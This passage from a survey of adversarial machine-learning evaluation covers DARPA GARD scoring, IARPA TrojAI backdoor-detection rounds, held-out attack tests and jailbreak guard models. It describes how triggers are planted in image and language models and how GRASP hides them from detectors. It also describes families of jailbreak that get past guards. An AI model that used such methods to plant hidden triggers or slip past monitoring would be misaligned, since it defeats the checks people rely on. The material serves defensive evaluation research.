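Another of DARPA's supplementary measures is $N-M$, the accuracy still missing once the defence is in place. DARPA warned in its call that people could game this measure by pairing a weak attack with a weak defence. Suppose an attack lowers accuracy only from 90% to 85%, and a defence brings it back to 86%. The shortfall is 4 points, which looks far better than the 40 points in the earlier example. The figure of merit is only 0.2, however, because the defence recovered one of the five points lost.

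But dividing by the damage helps only when the attack is also weak against the undefended system. An attack can defeat the undefended system and still be weak against the defence, as static attacks often are. In Armory's video tests, both strengths of the faint attack in the table reduced undefended accuracy to zero, yet compression's figure of merit was 0.88 against one and 0.25 against the other. So the same defence can pass the second-phase target or fail the first-phase one, depending on how strong an attack the evaluator allows.

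*ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) applied the same formula, under the name "defense recovery", to simulated robots that act on camera images. Compressing or smoothing the images recovered the most performance when the attacker ignored the defence, but also lost the most when the attacker took it into account. Adding random noise lost less only because it had recovered little, and its recovery was sometimes negative. The averages also hid large differences between the eight tasks. The defences helped most with sliding a plate and least with balancing a pole on a cart. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the filters blur the thin pole the controller has to see.

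The improvement ratio also requires the evaluator to attack the baseline and the new defence equally hard. $B$ for the satellite pictures is probably too high, because those attacks took no account of the compression. In the worked example, if an attack tailored to the baseline cut $B$ from 40% to 20%, the ratio would rise from 1.33 to 4 and clear the third-phase target without any change to the new defence. If the evaluator tailors the attack only to the new defence, the ratio will be too low.

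Very weak attacks also make the figure of merit erratic. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* measures speech recognition by the share of words the system gets wrong. The formula still works with an error rate because its numerator and denominator both change sign. One mild attack raised word errors only from 10% to 11%, and MP3 compression, the baseline defence, raised them to 17%, which gives a figure of merit of −6. Compression did do harm, but the score is so far below zero mostly because the formula divides by one percentage point.

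### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

Neither formula includes the defended system's clean accuracy, $C$. The figure of merit still indirectly limits how far $C$ can fall, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so $M$ measured against a good attack should not exceed $C$. In the worked example, a figure of merit of 0.95 requires 86% accuracy under attack, so clean accuracy can fall by at most 4 points from its original 90%. The first-phase targets require just over 49% accuracy under attack, so a defence could meet them even if it cut clean accuracy almost in half.

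How much this loss matters depends on how common attacks are. If a share $a$ of inputs is under attack, the defence makes the system right more often overall only when

$$a(M-P) > (1-a)(N-C)$$

Suppose the defence in the worked example reduces clean accuracy from 90% to 80%. It gains 40 points on attacked inputs and loses 10 on the others, so it raises overall accuracy only if attackers tamper with more than one input in five. Compressing the satellite pictures gained 34 points against the faint change and lost only one on clean pictures, so it raises overall accuracy if attackers tamper with more than about 3% of inputs. This calculation counts all mistakes as equally bad, but a mistake that an attacker has chosen may well do more damage than a random one.

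Some baseline defences reduce accuracy on clean data and recover none of the accuracy lost to an attack. In Armory's simulated driving videos, compression lowered a pedestrian tracker's score from 0.59 to 0.50 without an attack and left it at 0.18 under attack. Compression's figure of merit is zero, the same as for no defence, even though it makes the tracker worse.

Adversarial training, the baseline that DARPA suggested, also makes classifiers substantially less accurate on clean pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust model correctly classified 93.6% of clean pictures and 75.3% of attacked ones. The best ordinary model correctly classified 99.5% of clean pictures. Even if attacks reduced that ordinary model's accuracy to zero and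 had no effect on the robust model, the robust model's figure of merit would be 0.94, below 0.95, because of its lower clean accuracy.

The size of the loss also depends on the ordinary model used for comparison. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 models defended against small changes to every pixel, Bunzel found an average loss of 12.0 points relative to the best ordinary model, but 7.6 relative to ordinary models of the same or a similar design. GARD's evaluator faced the same choice with $N$, because teams could replace the supplied model with a different architecture if their defence needed one. Measuring $N$ on the team's own architecture isolates the effect of the defence, but leaves out any accuracy the team gave up by choosing a weaker architecture.

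### The practicality measures

DARPA wanted the evaluator to consider several other quantities alongside the two scores:

| Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Cost of training | Computation, time, access and knowledge needed to prepare the defended system |
| Cost of operation | The same for each use, with real-time defence separate from work that can wait |
| Computational effort | Number of operations in the best, average and worst case, and hours on standard processors |
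| Energy | Consumption, mainly for machines with tight limits on size, weight and power |
| Kinds of error | False alarms, misses, and failures against attacks that aim for a particular wrong answer |
| What the attack needed | Inside access, number of queries, or number of poisoned training examples |

Training and operation need separate entries because a model is trained once, but a defence may add computation for every input. Adversarial training is slow, as DARPA noted in its call, but the finished model runs at ordinary speed. A defence that runs the model on 20 altered copies of each picture and takes a vote needs no retraining but multiplies the computation by about 20. If one pass takes 10 milliseconds, the vote can take up to 200, or less if the passes run in parallel, and DARPA asked teams to state how far their computations could do so. A 200-millisecond delay hardly matters to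 someone sorting an archive of satellite pictures overnight, but a car travelling at 50 km/h covers nearly 3 metres in that time. The voting defence could therefore be impractical for the car even if it exceeded every accuracy target, and DARPA warned in the call that excessive computation could rule out such a defence.

DARPA asked for both operation counts and hours of computing time, since each has a weakness. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, notes that measured delay changes with the hardware, while counts can be reproduced. A count is useful only if it covers the operation that accounts for most of the computation. The survey also recommends measuring accuracy and timing together while the system is under attack. This matters for defences that run extra checks on suspicious inputs, because an attacker can try to make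 every input look suspicious. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), which proposes a defence of this kind, therefore reports the median delay, the delay that 10% of inputs exceed, and the delay when every input gets the extra checks.

Errors need to be broken down by type because two defences with the same accuracy can fail in different ways. DARPA wanted fewer misses in the second phase and better resistance to attacks that aim for a chosen wrong answer in the third. In Armory's driving tests, a medium-sized patch raised the number of non-existent objects reported by a camera-only detector from 1.2 to 12.4 per image, while the share of real objects it missed stayed at 39%. Using compression as a defence cut the non-existent objects to 6.8 per image but raised the share of missed objects to 51%. These figures are rough because they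 come from only 10 images, but they suggest that compression might suit a designer who worries about sudden braking and not one who worries about hitting pedestrians.

A speech recognition system may transcribe "he is a good person" as "he is a bad person", which gets only one word in five wrong but reverses the meaning. A later version of the Armory speech test therefore redefined an error as a transcript that contradicted the original sentence. With the loudest permitted disturbance, 98% of transcripts did so without a defence and 96% with MP3 compression.

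False alarms also make a system perform worse when nobody is attacking it. *The Price of Safety* (2026) cites a case where a detector's false alarms cut a language model's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%. When a defence filters poisoned training data, each false alarm discards a clean example. Armory's traffic-sign scenario checked whether the discarded clean examples were mainly of a few types of sign, since a filter could look accurate overall but leave the model badly trained on rare signs.

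The resources the attack needed may be the most useful of these measures for someone protecting a real system. A defence that raises the number of queries an attacker needs from 100 to 100,000 is valuable if the operator can cut off suspicious users. Yet $M$ could be the same with and without that defence if the evaluator allows the attacker a million queries. Similarly, in the traffic-sign poisoning scenario, the attacker could mislabel and mark from 1% to 30% of the training pictures of one type of sign, and an attacker who needs 30% is much easier to keep out than one who needs 1%.

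GARD probably did not collect everything on the list. Armory's *Measurement Overview* describes an optional record of processor time for running the model and preparing the attack, but no measure of energy. Even so, asking for such figures was unusual. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors and found that they almost never reported running time, memory use or the amount of computation.

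### Why GARD did not merge everything into one score

DARPA set numerical targets for recovered accuracy and asked the evaluator to interpret the results in light of the other measures. It didn't use a fixed formula for practicality because each GARD scenario had its own priorities, and a single formula would have been wrong for most of them.

A single score lets testers rank defences and stops a team from choosing, after the test, whichever measure makes its defence look best. *Robust Alignment* (2026), for example, compares training methods by the mean of clean accuracy and accuracy under attack. But a classifier that scores 90% clean and 30% under attack has the same mean as one that scores 62% and 58%, and few users would consider them equally good. Bunzel kept the two numbers separate for this reason, calling the trade-off inherently two-dimensional. The library documented in heart-library's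 *heart_library.metrics package* also reports clean accuracy, attacked accuracy and the size of the attacker's change separately.

SABER's merged score for attackers can give odd results. With equal weights, an attack that does no damage but takes half the time to prepare scores 1.2, the same as the attack that halves the vehicle's speed.

GARD's approach has the disadvantage of leaving much to the evaluator's judgement. The call sets no limit on the computation, delay or lost clean accuracy that a defence may incur before it fails. A team could not know in advance whether three more points of recovered accuracy would justify doubling the computation, and an outsider could not check whether the evaluator treated two teams alike. *Gandalf the Red* (2025), a study of defences for language models, proposes measuring security and usefulness separately and choosing the measures and their weights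 for each application, which at least makes the judgement explicit. DARPA could also have fixed limits for each scenario, such as 50 milliseconds per image and one point of lost clean accuracy, and ranked the defences that stayed within them by $M$. GARD's rules allowed scenarios to constrain the defender in this way, but DARPA left the limits to the evaluator.

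## IARPA's TrojAI programme: finding hidden triggers in successive sealed rounds

Someone who buys or downloads a finished AI model usually cannot see what data it was trained on. In *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, Majurski, Juba and colleagues describe how a saboteur could exploit this to plant a backdoor. The saboteur adds a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them to a traffic-sign classifier's training data and labels them as speed-limit signs. The finished classifier passes normal tests but mistakes a stop sign with a yellow square for a speed-limit sign.

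IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, wanted software that could find such backdoors before anyone used a model. It announced the Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme in February 2019, the same month as GARD. The defence under test was a detector, a program that inspects a model and gives the probability that it contains a hidden trigger. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, explain that the detectors had to work on finished models because buyers often have no access to the training data.

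### Sealed tests on NIST's machines

NIST led the testing. Over the programme the testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers, and divided the models in most rounds into three sets. NIST released the training set so that teams could build detectors from labelled examples, and kept the test and holdout sets on its own machines. In round 1 the training set had 1,000 models and the other two had 100 each.

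Teams submitted each detector as a container, a package holding a program and everything it needs to run. NIST ran the container with no network connection and posted the score on a public leaderboard, which researchers outside the programme could also enter. IARPA wanted detectors that worked unaided. Testing them this way was more complicated than sending the test models to the teams, but it prevented people from examining the models by hand.

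A team could submit about every 12 hours. Even when a test set is sealed, a team can use repeated submissions to keep whichever changes raise its score, gradually fitting its detector to models it has never seen. The holdout set checked for this. When round 1 closed, TrojAI (2020) announced that several teams had also met the target on the holdout models.

Within a round, all three sets came from the same process, so unfamiliar kinds of trigger or model appeared only when NIST changed the process for the next round. NIST's *License* also let its staff experiment with submitted detectors when designing later rounds, so they could learn from the defences.

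### Scoring a probability

The first main score was cross-entropy. If $p$ is the detector's probability that a model contains a trigger, and $y$ is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, the score for that model is

$$-\big[y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

The leaderboard showed the average over all test models, and lower was better. A detector that assigns every model a 50% probability of containing a trigger scores $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. TrojAI set its target for the early rounds at half of that, 0.345. A detector could reach the target by giving the right answer a probability of about 71% every time.

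Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose two detectors are each right about 95 models in 100. The first always puts 95% on its answer and scores 0.20, well within the target. The second always puts 99.99% on its answer and misses the target with 0.46, mostly because of its five mistakes. In round 2, one team's detector ranked models better than chance but had a cross-entropy of 6.19, about nine times the score from answering 50% throughout. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and soon learned to avoid values near 0 and 1.

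NIST eventually made the area under the detection curve (AUC) the main score. The curve plots the share of triggered models that a detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags, as the alarm threshold changes. The AUC is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen triggered model a higher probability of having a trigger than a randomly chosen clean one. If two triggered models get 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean ones get 0.6 and 0.1, the triggered model ranks higher in three of the four triggered-clean pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

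This removed the reward for adjusting probabilities, but it also hid the problem of choosing a threshold. A detector that gives every clean model 0.98 and every triggered model 0.99 has a perfect AUC, yet a buyer checking a single model would need to know that the threshold lies between those two numbers.

### What changed from round to round

After a dry run, NIST began with models that classified invented traffic signs pasted onto street scenes. The usual trigger was a coloured polygon. Round 1 used three model designs, and round 2 used many more. The models in round 3 were adversarially trained. Kulp-McDowall, a technical adviser to the programme, explained that NIST varied the adversarial training method to see how it affected detection.

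The triggers became more selective too. Some worked only on one type of sign, in one position or in one colour. Others replaced the polygon with a filter that tinted the whole picture, which challenged detectors designed to look for a small patch.

The table gives the AUC of leading detectors of two kinds. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger, while weight analysis looks for statistical traces of it in the model's weights. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

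| Round | Date | Task and main change | Training models | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jun 2020 | Traffic signs, three designs | 1,000 | 0.91 | – |
| 2 | Aug 2020 | Many designs | 1,104 | 0.91 | – |
| 3 | Dec 2020 | Adversarial training | 1,008 | 0.92 | – |
| 4 | Feb 2021 | Up to two triggers per model | 1,007 | 0.93 | – |
| 5 | Mar 2021 | Judging whether text is positive or negative | 1,656 | 0.95 | – |
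| 6 | Apr 2021 | Same task, more designs | 48 | 0.94 | – |
| 7 | May 2021 | Finding names in text | 192 | 0.92 | – |
| 8 | Sep 2021 | Answering questions about a text | 120 | 0.92 | – |
| 9 | Jan 2022 | All three language tasks | 210 | 0.92 | – |
| 10 | Aug 2022 | Locating objects in pictures | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Sep 2022 | Traffic signs, up to four triggers | 288 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| 12 | Dec 2022 | Spotting malicious PDF files | 120 | – | 0.99 |
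| 13 | Feb 2023 | Locating objects, more varied data | 121 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Jul 2023 | Agents crossing a grid | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Aug 2023 | Answering questions again | 120 | – | 0.97 |
| 16 | Aug 2023 | Grid with random obstacles | 222 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 17 | Nov 2023 | Spotting malicious Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 18 | Feb 2024 | Spotting malicious network traffic | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
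| 19 | Apr 2024 | Large language models | 12 | 1.00 | – |

The best scores hardly changed over the first nine rounds, even when NIST switched from images to text. They also held steady when NIST cut the number of training models from 1,656 to 48 between rounds 5 and 6 to encourage more general detectors. Round 5 is weak evidence, though, because teams solved it at once and some of its supposedly clean models contained triggers.

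Two later changes did reduce performance. Weight analysis did well in round 10, which used two model designs and one image dataset, but its score fell to 0.75 when round 13 added more designs and datasets. Neither approach scored far above 0.7 on network traffic.

The perfect score in round 19 comes from only 12 test models. A random ranking would be very unlikely to produce it, but 12 models are too few to tell an excellent detector from a good one. The triggers were also unusually easy to find. The testers had trained each model on an exact phrase and an exact reply, and the model had seen the phrase so often that it would reveal it. When prompted with "mercury", one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. The testers later planted triggers that changed the kind of answer rather than producing an exact reply. For instance, a trigger could make the model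 answer correctly and then advertise an invented product.

### How the detectors worked, and how long they took

Weight analysis computes statistics on each layer's weights, such as the largest value, the average and the spread, without running the model. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the released models to tell triggered models from clean ones. It can be very fast. One team's detector processed all the PDF models in 613 seconds, although the more complicated version the team used in round 13 took over 34 hours.

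Weight analysis works best when the models are small and there are plenty of examples to learn from. It also works better when all the models are modified copies of one pre-trained original, because the detector can subtract the original and examine what is left. Models trained from scratch differ from one another in many harmless ways. One detector that scored 0.99 in round 11 had AUCs ranging from 0.44 to 1.00 on four groups of models from another competition, all trained from scratch. Sorting the weights by size before comparing them raised the lowest result to 0.87. Some of the high scores for weight analysis therefore probably reflect how the testers built the models.

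Trigger inversion starts from a few clean inputs and a wrong answer that a saboteur might want, then uses the gradient to search for one small change that produces this answer on all the inputs. If a small patch is enough, the model is suspect, and the buyer has the patch as evidence. Reese and colleagues consider this arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew.

It can raise false alarms, because clean models also have weaknesses. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognise cows, and a patch that exploits such a shortcut can look like a planted trigger. A team from Purdue University compared each suspicious patch with the ordinary differences between the two classes involved, and dismissed the patch if it largely matched those differences. This raised the accuracy of one existing detector by 17% to 41%.

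The search is also slow because it must cover every wrong answer the saboteur might have chosen. In models that locate objects, it must consider which object the trigger affects and where it sits. NIST allowed 10 minutes per model in round 10, but several existing detectors needed 50 hours on average. The Purdue team's ODSCAN finished in a few hundred seconds and reached an AUC of 0.95 in that round. It first picked the most likely pairs of classes, then dropped unpromising candidates after a few steps. The time limit favoured methods that could rule out most possibilities early, and a buyer with a week to check one important model might choose a slower one.

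For language models, the same team searched for the planted reply instead of the trigger. Its program, BAIT, tries each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary as the start of a reply to many unrelated prompts, and checks whether the model continues with unusual certainty. This suits a fixed sentence like those in round 19, but would probably work less well for an advertisement that the model words differently each time.

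### Old detectors on new rounds

The steady scores in the table came from detectors that teams had rebuilt or retrained for each round. To find out how well a finished detector worked after a change, the testers ran the detectors from rounds 2, 3 and 4 on the models from all three rounds, which all used traffic signs.

A team including Purdue and Rutgers universities built detectors for round 2 that did well on that round, carried over slightly to round 3 and did poorly on round 4. None of its round 3 detectors did well on round 4. Its round 4 detectors did well on rounds 2 and 4 and moderately on round 3. Round 4 detectors from another team, at the research institute SRI International, did well on round 4 but poorly on rounds 2 and 3.

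Reese and colleagues count the first team's widening range as a success for the programme. That is fair as a measure of breadth, but NIST had already released models from the earlier rounds when the team built its later detectors. Only old detectors tested on newer rounds faced changes their builders could not have prepared for, and they performed poorly.

Two later methods were exceptions. SRI built a detector for round 14 that measures how an agent's decisions respond to small changes in what it observes. The trigger was an artificial alteration of the agent's observations in that round and a cross-shaped pattern of obstacles in round 16. The detector scored 0.99 in round 14 and 0.98 in round 16 without any adjustment. BAIT scored 1.00 at its first attempt on a revised version of round 19. Both methods look for the backdoor's effect on the model's behaviour, which may be why a new trigger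 did not defeat them, though the tasks also stayed similar.

The testers tried to run old traffic-sign detectors on round 11, but the detectors could not load the newer models after an update to a common software library.

The testers also looked for features that make triggers hard to find, and their findings differed between rounds. Detectors performed worse on less accurate models in round 4, but on more accurate models in round 11. The round 4 analysis covered about 300 models, although the round's settings allowed roughly 900 million combinations. NIST warned on the leaderboard that a score applied only to the dataset tested and did not measure a detector's general quality.

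### Removing a trigger

From June 2024, some rounds asked teams to make a model safe to use instead of deciding whether to trust it. NIST scored this with a measure called fidelity:

$$\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}\times\frac{C_1}{C_0}$$

Here $A$ is the attack success rate and $C$ the clean accuracy, before (0) and after (1) the treatment. As with other merged scores, very different results can have the same fidelity. A treatment that halves the attack success rate with no loss of accuracy scores 0.5, as does one that stops the attack completely but halves the accuracy.

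On traffic signs, removing selected weights scored 0.52, while an SRI program that corrects the model's internal signals as it runs scored above 0.9. On language models, with a general knowledge test in place of clean accuracy, the best score on a December 2024 leaderboard was also 0.52. A treatment can also damage a model that had no trigger. Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as unsolved.

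### Planted triggers and real ones

The basic situation in TrojAI is realistic, because anyone can download a public model, retrain it to add a trigger and upload it again under a similar name. However, a real saboteur might not choose the same triggers as NIST.

Coloured polygons on invented traffic signs suit experiments because testers can vary one property at a time. Later rounds used triggers that an attacker could more easily arrange in the world. In round 16, the trigger was a cross of obstacles, which could occur by chance without anyone tampering with the agent's sensors. This realism did not make detection harder, since the leading detector in that round scored 1.00. How subtle a trigger looked to people did not predict how hard it was to detect either. In round 11, detectors were over 20 percentage points less accurate on triggered models that had only polygons than on those with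 a picture-wide filter.

The testers also excluded 28,235 models that either fell short of their accuracy requirements or were surplus, so the models in the official sets had learned their task, and usually their trigger, well. A saboteur might accept a trigger that works only some of the time if it is harder to find. Researchers have also planted triggers in language models by editing the weights directly, using only 15 pairs of examples, and have made a whole topic, such as computer science, act as the trigger. A search for a particular word or phrase would be unlikely to find a topic trigger.

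Triggers were far more common in the tests than they are likely to be in the models people download. Suppose a detector catches 90% of models with triggers and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. When half the models contain a trigger, as in TrojAI, nine alarms in ten are correct. If only one model in a thousand contains one, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct, even though the AUC is the same.

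A real saboteur could also design the trigger to evade the detectors that buyers use. While preparing the Android round, the testers tried an existing detector against several ways of planting triggers. Its AUC was 0.87 overall but 0.62 against one of them. Researchers at Indiana University, one of the programme's own teams, developed a method called GRASP to evade gradient-based inversion, which searches for the trigger. They had observed that a backdoored model's output changes unusually slowly around inputs that carry the trigger, which makes the search easier. GRASP trains the model so that this no longer holds. In their experiments, the trigger still worked but the search missed it.

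## Testing defences on types of attack left out of training

Within a TrojAI round, the sealed test models contained the same kinds of trigger as the models NIST had released for practice. A held-out test is stricter because the evaluator scores the defence on types of attack that the builder did not use to train or tune it. The held-out attacks can be old and well known, provided they played no part in building the defence.

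### The 2019 test for image classifiers

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) made this design into a standard test for image classifiers. At the time, most developers trained their classifiers against one of two attacks. The per-pixel attack ($L_\infty$) can change every pixel, but none by more than a fixed amount. The overall attack ($L_2$) limits the combined size of the changes, so it can change a few pixels a lot.

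The test used six other attacks. One warps the picture slightly. Three cover parts of it with fog, snow or a wavy texture. One alters the compressed form in which JPEG files store a picture, and the last limits the total size of the pixel changes ($L_1$). For fog and snow, the attacker searches for the pattern that misleads the model most, whereas random fog or snow has little effect.

Some attacks are harder to withstand than others, so raw accuracy would not show whether a defence had done well. Kang and colleagues therefore compared each defence with a specialist, a model trained against the very attack in question. Their score is called Unforeseen Adversarial Robustness (UAR):

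$$\text{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\text{ATA}(A,\varepsilon_k)}$$

Here $A$ is the attack, $\varepsilon_1$ to $\varepsilon_6$ are six levels of its strength, Acc is the accuracy of the defended model $M$, and ATA is the best accuracy any specialist reached at each strength. According to OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the defence does about as well as one whose builder knew the attack beforehand.

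Against the bending attack, the specialists' accuracies at the six strengths were 85.9%, 83.2%, 78.1%, 75.6%, 57.0% and 22.5%, which add up to 402.3. Suppose a defence that was not trained on bending has accuracies of 80%, 72%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 2%. These add up to 244, so its score is 100 × 244/402.3, or 60.7.

Adding the accuracies before dividing keeps the score steady. At the greatest strength of the JPEG attack, the best specialist was right only 1.1% of the time, so a defence that was right 2% of the time would score 182 if that strength were scored alone. Dividing by such small numbers also made GARD's improvement ratio erratic. However, adding first means that the strongest attacks hardly affect the score. A defence that matched the bending specialists at the five lower strengths and failed completely at the highest would still score 94.

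The range of attack strengths tested can also determine the result. One model trained on the overall attack seemed to resist slight bending well, but strong bending defeated it. Kang and colleagues started each range where a specialist was almost as accurate as an ordinary model on clean pictures, and ended it where the specialist's accuracy fell below 25% or the pictures began to confuse people.

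They trained 48 models to sort pictures into 100 classes. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent, followed by UAR scores, for an undefended model and four of the defended ones:

| Trained against | Clean accuracy | Per-pixel attack | Overall attack | Mean of the six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel attack, up to 4 steps | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
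| Per-pixel attack, up to 32 steps | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| Overall attack | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| Both attacks | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Some protection carried over, since training against the overall attack raised the mean score on held-out attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. But increasing per-pixel training from 4 brightness steps to 32 improved the score on the per-pixel attack and made the model worse against nearly everything else. An evaluator who tested only the per-pixel attack would have picked the 32-step model as the better defence. Training against bending had a similar effect. The model trained against the strongest bending scored 91 on bending and 31 on the per-pixel attack, while one trained against milder bending scored 68 and 37.

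Training on both standard attacks took twice the computation of training on the overall attack and gained a tenth of a point. AugMix, which trains on randomly altered pictures without any attacker, raised the held-out mean of another model from 13.2 to 23.2 without reducing clean accuracy. Training against the overall attack gives much more protection, but it reduced clean accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

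### The average attack and the worst one

Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, ran a larger test on the small CIFAR-10 pictures. They took 16 defended models and attacked each in nine ways at 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks. No model had trained on all of them. For each attack $P$, they divided the model's accuracy by a specialist's accuracy, and then reported both the average and the lowest of these ratios:

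$$\text{average}=100\times\operatorname*{mean}_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}\qquad\text{worst}=100\times\min_{P}\frac{\text{acc}(P)}{\text{acc}^*(P)}$$

The highest average score was 67.76, but the highest worst-case score was only 3.30, from a different model.

The figure of 3.30 is a percentage of the specialist's accuracy, not the defended model's own accuracy. If the specialist got 60% of the attacked pictures right, the defended model got about 2% right. Since no specialist can exceed 100%, the model's accuracy on its worst attack was at most 3.3%. Random guessing among ten classes would get 10%, but a model can do worse than chance because the attacker is trying to make it answer wrongly.

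The average score can also rise when the worst-case score does not. When Dai and colleagues trained a model for longer, its average rose but its worst case fell, mainly because of a bending attack. Adding a million artificial training pictures improved the average but barely changed the worst case.

The worst-case score is less useful for choosing between defences, because even the top three models failed, with scores of 3.30, 3.04 and 2.47. The lowest ratio also depends on which attacks the evaluator includes, since adding an attack can only lower the ratio or leave it unchanged. Scores for each type of attack are more informative. Attacks that move pixels around were the hardest to resist. Averaged over the 20 strengths, the best model scored 38.48 against bending, and another scored 50.35 against a related attack that shifts pixels slightly.

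Even 3.30 understates the damage a real attacker could do, because it comes from applying one attack to every picture. An attacker could choose whichever of the 180 attacks worked best on each picture, and Carlini and colleagues recommend that evaluators do the same.

### Holding out families of jailbreak

In *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the design to a guard model, a separate language model that labels each prompt safe or unsafe before the main model answers. They trained the guard against an automated attacker over 20 rounds. In each round, the attacker looked for disguises that would fool the current guard, and the guard then trained on the results. The attacker's collection of strategies grew from 50 to 200.

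Qi and colleagues kept some families of jailbreak out of the whole process. They grouped jailbreaks by how they work rather than how they are worded. Hiding a request in a detective story or a stage play would probably count as one family, and writing it in code as another. They applied 30 strategies from the held-out families to 100 harmful requests that were also new to the guard. A similarity filter and a manual review removed anything that matched the training material.

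The held-out attacks got past the guard 54% of the time when the attacker's collection had 50 strategies, and 26% of the time when it had 200. The final rate was 49% for a guard trained against a fixed collection of 50, and 38% for one trained against a collection that grew but was not adapted to the guard's current weaknesses. So training on a greater variety of attacks helped against unfamiliar families, and aiming those attacks at the guard's current mistakes helped further.

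The finished guard let through nearly all ordinary questions. It blocked 20% of one set of harmless requests designed to provoke false refusals, compared with 41% for the best rival.

The 26% is probably too low for a determined attacker, because Qi and colleagues prepared the held-out prompts once and did not revise them after seeing the guard's answers. Two rival guards in the same study caught 85% and 89% of harmful prompts on fixed benchmarks, but the automated attacker got past both on 99% of requests when it had up to 60 tries per request.

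Qi and colleagues also acknowledge that the "unseen" attack families may not all have been new to the guard. It started from Qwen3Guard, an existing model whose makers may have trained it on some of them. Earlier exposure alone could not explain the fall from 54% to 26%, because the starting model was the same throughout, but it could have made the improvement easier.

### Who decides that an attack is of a new type?

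The difficulty of the test depends largely on how the evaluator divides attacks into types. The model that Kang and colleagues trained against the overall attack scores 79.6 if the evaluator holds out only the per-pixel attack, but averages 50.7 if the evaluator holds out the six others. Those six include the attack that limits the plain sum of the pixel changes, which is mathematically close to the overall attack. A stricter evaluator would exclude it from the held-out set, and the mean would probably fall.

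Dai and colleagues treat each strength of an attack as a separate attack, so for a model trained on changes up to size 0.50, a change of size 0.51 counts as a new attack. This definition is reasonable for checking whether a defence collapses just past the limit its builder had in mind, but few people would call the larger change an unforeseen type of attack.

Text has no agreed measure of distance, so choosing which attacks to leave out is harder. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), an unseen attack is a variant of a strategy the defence has already met, such as the same trick with a different code. The best defence cut the success of such variants more than 15-fold. Qi and colleagues held out whole attack mechanisms, and their training roughly halved attack success. Both results could be described as "protection against unseen attacks", although "unseen" means something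 different in each. The two studies also used different models and defences, so the choice of held-out attacks does not explain all of the difference in results.

Splitting attacks by date avoids having to decide what counts as a separate type. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) sorted 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023 by date. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months.

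This is much milder than the results for held-out families, probably because of how the jailbreaks were collected. Many came from a website where users voted for their favourites, and the researchers sampled them according to those votes, so popular old jailbreaks kept appearing in later months. The researchers also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. A split by date measures how quickly attacks change in practice, and a determined attacker may be able to change them much faster.

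A held-out attack can also stop being held out if developers later train on it. Kang and colleagues published their six attacks and asked researchers not to train on them, but nothing enforces the request. NIST could enforce its rule because the sealed models never left its machines. In DARWIN, the team that built the guard also chose the held-out families. An outside evaluator would remove that conflict of interest but would still have to decide what counts as a family. Publishing a separate score for every attack helps more, because readers can then regroup the attacks as they see fit. Even so, these scores may not show how well a defence would handle attacks that nobody has tested.

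### Measuring recovery

Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argued that no single model is likely to withstand every future attack, so a defence should also come with a way to update it quickly. They called this property adversarial resilience. Suppose a new attack appears, $K_{\text{old}}$ is the set of attacks known before it and $K_{\text{new}}$ also includes the new one. $M$ is the model in use at that moment, $M_{\Delta t}$ is the updated model a short time $\Delta t$ later, and $L$ is the error rate under attack. Resilience then has four conditions. The limits in the last column are invented, for a filter that screens prompts:

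| Condition | In symbols | Example limit |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacks still mostly fail | $L(M,K_{\text{old}})\le\delta_k$ | 5% |
| The new attack does limited damage at first | $L(M,K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_u$ | 40% |
| The update brings the error back down | $L(M_{\Delta t},K_{\text{new}})\le\delta_k$ | 5% within 24 hours |
| The system stays accurate without an attack | Clean error $\le\delta_c$ | 1% |

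A held-out test measures only the second condition. Measuring the third requires a new kind of experiment, in which the evaluator shows the defence a few examples of an attack, lets it update and then tests it again.

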